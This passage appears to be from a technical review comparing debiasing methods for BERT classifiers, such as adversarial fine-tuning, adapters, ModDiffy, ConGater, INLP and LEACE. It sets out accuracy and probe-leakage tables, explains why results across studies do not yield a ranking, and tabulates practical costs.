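Hauzenberger and colleagues compared more of the alternatives on far more data, using about 430,000 biographies labelled with occupation and gender, and about 62,000 tweets labelled for hate speech and dialect. The table shows averages over repeated runs with BERT-base. Chance is 50% for both probes. All the methods except INLP, the repeated projection method, used an adversary.

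| | Occupation accuracy | Gender probe | Hate-speech accuracy | Dialect probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 84.1% | 67.2% | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 84.2% | 56.9% | 81.9% | 84.5% |
| Adapter | 84.6% | 60.8% | 80.5% | 65.6% |
| ModDiffy, post-hoc module | 84.5% | 61.6% | 81.3% | 66.0% |
| ModDiffy, parallel module | 84.2% | 53.7% | 81.2% | 75.4% |
| INLP | 66.2% | 50.5% | 71.6% | 50.2% |

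On biographies, the adversarial methods did not reduce accuracy, and the parallel module removed the most gender information. On hate speech, the adapter removed the most dialect information of any adversarial method but was 1.5 points less accurate than plain fine-tuning. Most of that loss came from using an adapter at all, since an adapter trained only on the task reached 80.9% accuracy.

The parallel module hid gender better than the post-hoc module in biographies, but the post-hoc module hid dialect better in tweets, at about the same accuracy. Hauzenberger and colleagues warn that the hate-speech results varied a lot between runs, which they attribute to the small dataset. On the dialect probe, the standard deviation was 3.7 points for the parallel module and 3.9 for adversarial fine-tuning.

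Masoudian and colleagues, from the same university, repeated part of this experiment when they tested ConGater. Their results for BERT-base on the same two datasets are below.

| | Occupation accuracy | Gender probe | Hate-speech accuracy | Dialect probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 84.6% | 67.3% | 81.0% | 92.9% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 84.0% | 60.8% | 81.0% | 84.4% |
| Adapter with adversary | 84.2% | 61.9% | 79.8% | 75.6% |
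| ConGater, full strength | 85.0% | 58.7% | 81.0% | 67.5% |

Most rows in the two tables agree well, but the adapter's dialect leakage is 10 points higher in the later study than in the earlier one. The later study reported the average of five probes and the earlier one the best of five, which should have made the later figure lower. Results for the same method on the same texts can therefore differ between two studies by as much as results for rival methods differ within one, so it is unsafe to rank ConGater against ModDiffy by comparing the two tables.

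Accuracy losses probably stay small only when the model has spare capacity. In Hauzenberger and colleagues' experiments with BERT-Mini, adversarial fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on biographies and 2.1 on hate speech, and the parallel module lowered it by 1.4 and 1.9. The post-hoc module raised accuracy by 0.2 points on biographies and lowered it by 0.5 on hate speech.

Accuracy losses also depend on the training data. Within each occupation, the balanced training set had equal numbers of women and men, so gender was of little use for predicting the label, and removing it reduced accuracy only slightly. A developer with skewed data and too few examples to balance them can expect a larger loss. For example, Obliviator lost 15 points on tweets where dialect and sentiment were strongly correlated, though it also removed far more of the dialect information.

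INLP hid the attribute by far the most effectively, but it also reduced task accuracy the most. It lowered task accuracy by 18 points on biographies and 10 on hate speech. On the PAN16 tweets, removing age from BERT-base left task accuracy at 49.8%, which is chance for a task with two equally common labels. Probe accuracy near 50% isn't very impressive when the vectors have lost so much other information.

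These figures shouldn't count against vector editing in general, since LEACE lowered accuracy by only 2 points on a similar set of biographies and the conditional autoencoder lowered it by about 6. Both of those results used a frozen BERT, whose accuracy was about 80% before the edit, so the loss is a few points larger for a developer who could have fine-tuned the model.

### Why the results don't add up to a ranking

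Dual Filter beat ModDiffy on dementia, and ModDiffy's parallel module beat adversarial fine-tuning on biographies. These results don't establish that Dual Filter would beat adversarial fine-tuning, because the two comparisons measured different things under different conditions.

| | Dementia study | ModDiffy study |
|---|---|---|
| Task measure | AUPRC | Accuracy |
| Bias measure | ΔFPR, from the model's outputs | Probe accuracy, from its internal vectors |
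| Training examples | 480, with duplicates | Tens to hundreds of thousands |
| Link between attribute and label in training | α = 3 | Balanced within each label, for biographies and hate speech |
| Test data | α = 1/3 | Same mix as the full dataset |

A method can do well on one bias measure and badly on the other. Han and colleagues' adversaries greatly reduced the gap in true positive rates but left almost all the leakage. ModDiffy might hide gender well from a probe but leave a large ΔFPR after a shift, and Dual Filter might do the opposite. Sheng and colleagues could have partly tested this by training a probe on each of their models.

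There seems to be no benchmark from 2025 or 2026 that compares ablation, adversarial training, adapters and representation editing on one task. The closest is a software package by Pérez-Peralta and colleagues, who fine-tuned BERT on nine language tasks with eight debiasing methods. These include adapters and a difference subnetwork, but not ablation, adversarial training or projection. The tasks also have no sensitive attribute linked to the labels, so the results show only the general accuracy loss from debiasing.

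The effect on task accuracy is hard to judge from the averages that Pérez-Peralta and colleagues report. Their best method, a penalty that makes attention spread more evenly over a text, appears to improve BERT's average score from 77.4 to 78.8, and they recommend it as an appealing alternative. The whole gain comes from one task, working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, where the score rose from 38.0% to 53.5%, while the average on the other tasks hardly changed. Plain BERT's 38.0% is worse than guessing between the two labels, so the rise is probably weak evidence of better understanding. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues say the experiment needs repeated runs and more careful tuning.

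*Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) compares adversarial training with concept removal in image classifiers. A concept bottleneck model scores an image for a list of concepts that people can name, then uses those scores to classify it. Adversarial training made the model fairer but lowered its accuracy by 0.7% to 1.3%. Deleting the biased concepts and retraining the model did not make it fairer, which surprised the researchers. Retraining may explain this, because it lets the model pick up gender from the remaining concepts. Dual Filter doesn't retrain after masking, so the result may not apply to it.

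Researchers who edit vectors mostly compare their methods with other vector-editing methods. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), which also uses biographies, compares its method with two earlier nonlinear ones. Simai and colleagues also used other erasure methods as baselines.

This leaves some important pairings untested:

- **Dual Filter or ECF against adversarial fine-tuning.** Zhang and colleagues did compare learned masks with an adversary on toxic tweets, but they chose the masks in a different way and rebalanced the data only for the masks.
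- **Dual Filter or ECF against LEACE, Obliviator or the conditional autoencoder.** Nobody seems to have compared these on any task.
- **ModDiffy or ConGater against the newer erasure methods.** The comparison with INLP is the only one of this kind in either study.

The second gap would be the easiest to fill. Anyone with one of the fine-tuned dementia classifiers could fit LEACE to its final vectors in seconds and add the result to the plot of AUPRC against ΔFPR. The fit should use only healthy speakers, so that the edit doesn't remove signs of dementia.

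### Practical costs

Accuracy isn't the only cost. The methods also differ in the labels and training they need, and in what a developer can change afterwards.

| | Dual Filter | Adversarial fine-tuning | ModDiffy and ConGater | LEACE | Conditional autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attribute labels** | For the gender training run | During training | While the modules train | To fit the edit | To train the encoder |
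| **Training runs** | Two, for any number of settings | One per strength and per combination of attributes | One model, plus a module per attribute | None beyond the classifier | One small network per strength, plus a new head |
| **Extra work per prediction** | None | None | None for ModDiffy; a small layer in every block for ConGater | One matrix multiplication, or none if merged into the head | One pass through a small network |
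| **Reversible** | Yes, with the saved weights | Only by keeping a separate ordinary model | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the original head |
| **Adjustable after training** | Yes, by changing k | No | ConGater by a dial; ModDiffy on or off | On or off | No |
| **Guarantee** | None | None for an actual training run | None | No linear classifier beats a constant prediction, on the data used for the fit | Only for an ideal solution |

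ECF has mostly the same table entries as Dual Filter but needs 15 training runs on BERT-base. ModDiffy's modules also take longer to train than it appears from the table. Hauzenberger and colleagues trained them for 30 epochs, compared with 20 for the other methods, because a module needs time to recover after most of its changes are removed.

*You Only Debias Once* (2025) trains one classifier on BERT's vectors and lets the user choose the balance between accuracy and fairness when running the model. On toxic comments, with gender as the sensitive attribute, this single model produced a whole trade-off curve, while each competing method had to train 20 models to produce one.

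*Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) uses textual profiles instead of attribute labels to find the directions to erase. Its method works best when it removes 50 directions, whereas the version with labels removes only about as many as there are groups. Removing more directions is more likely to remove task information too, so a developer who uses this method to avoid labeling may lose accuracy.

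Every method also needs some labelled data for choosing its settings. Even with LEACE, the developer has to choose which layer to edit. For a classifier that may face a distribution shift, the link between gender and dementia in those data should differ from the link in the training set. The Pittsburgh corpus has only 98 healthy speakers, so setting enough of them aside would noticeably shrink the training set.
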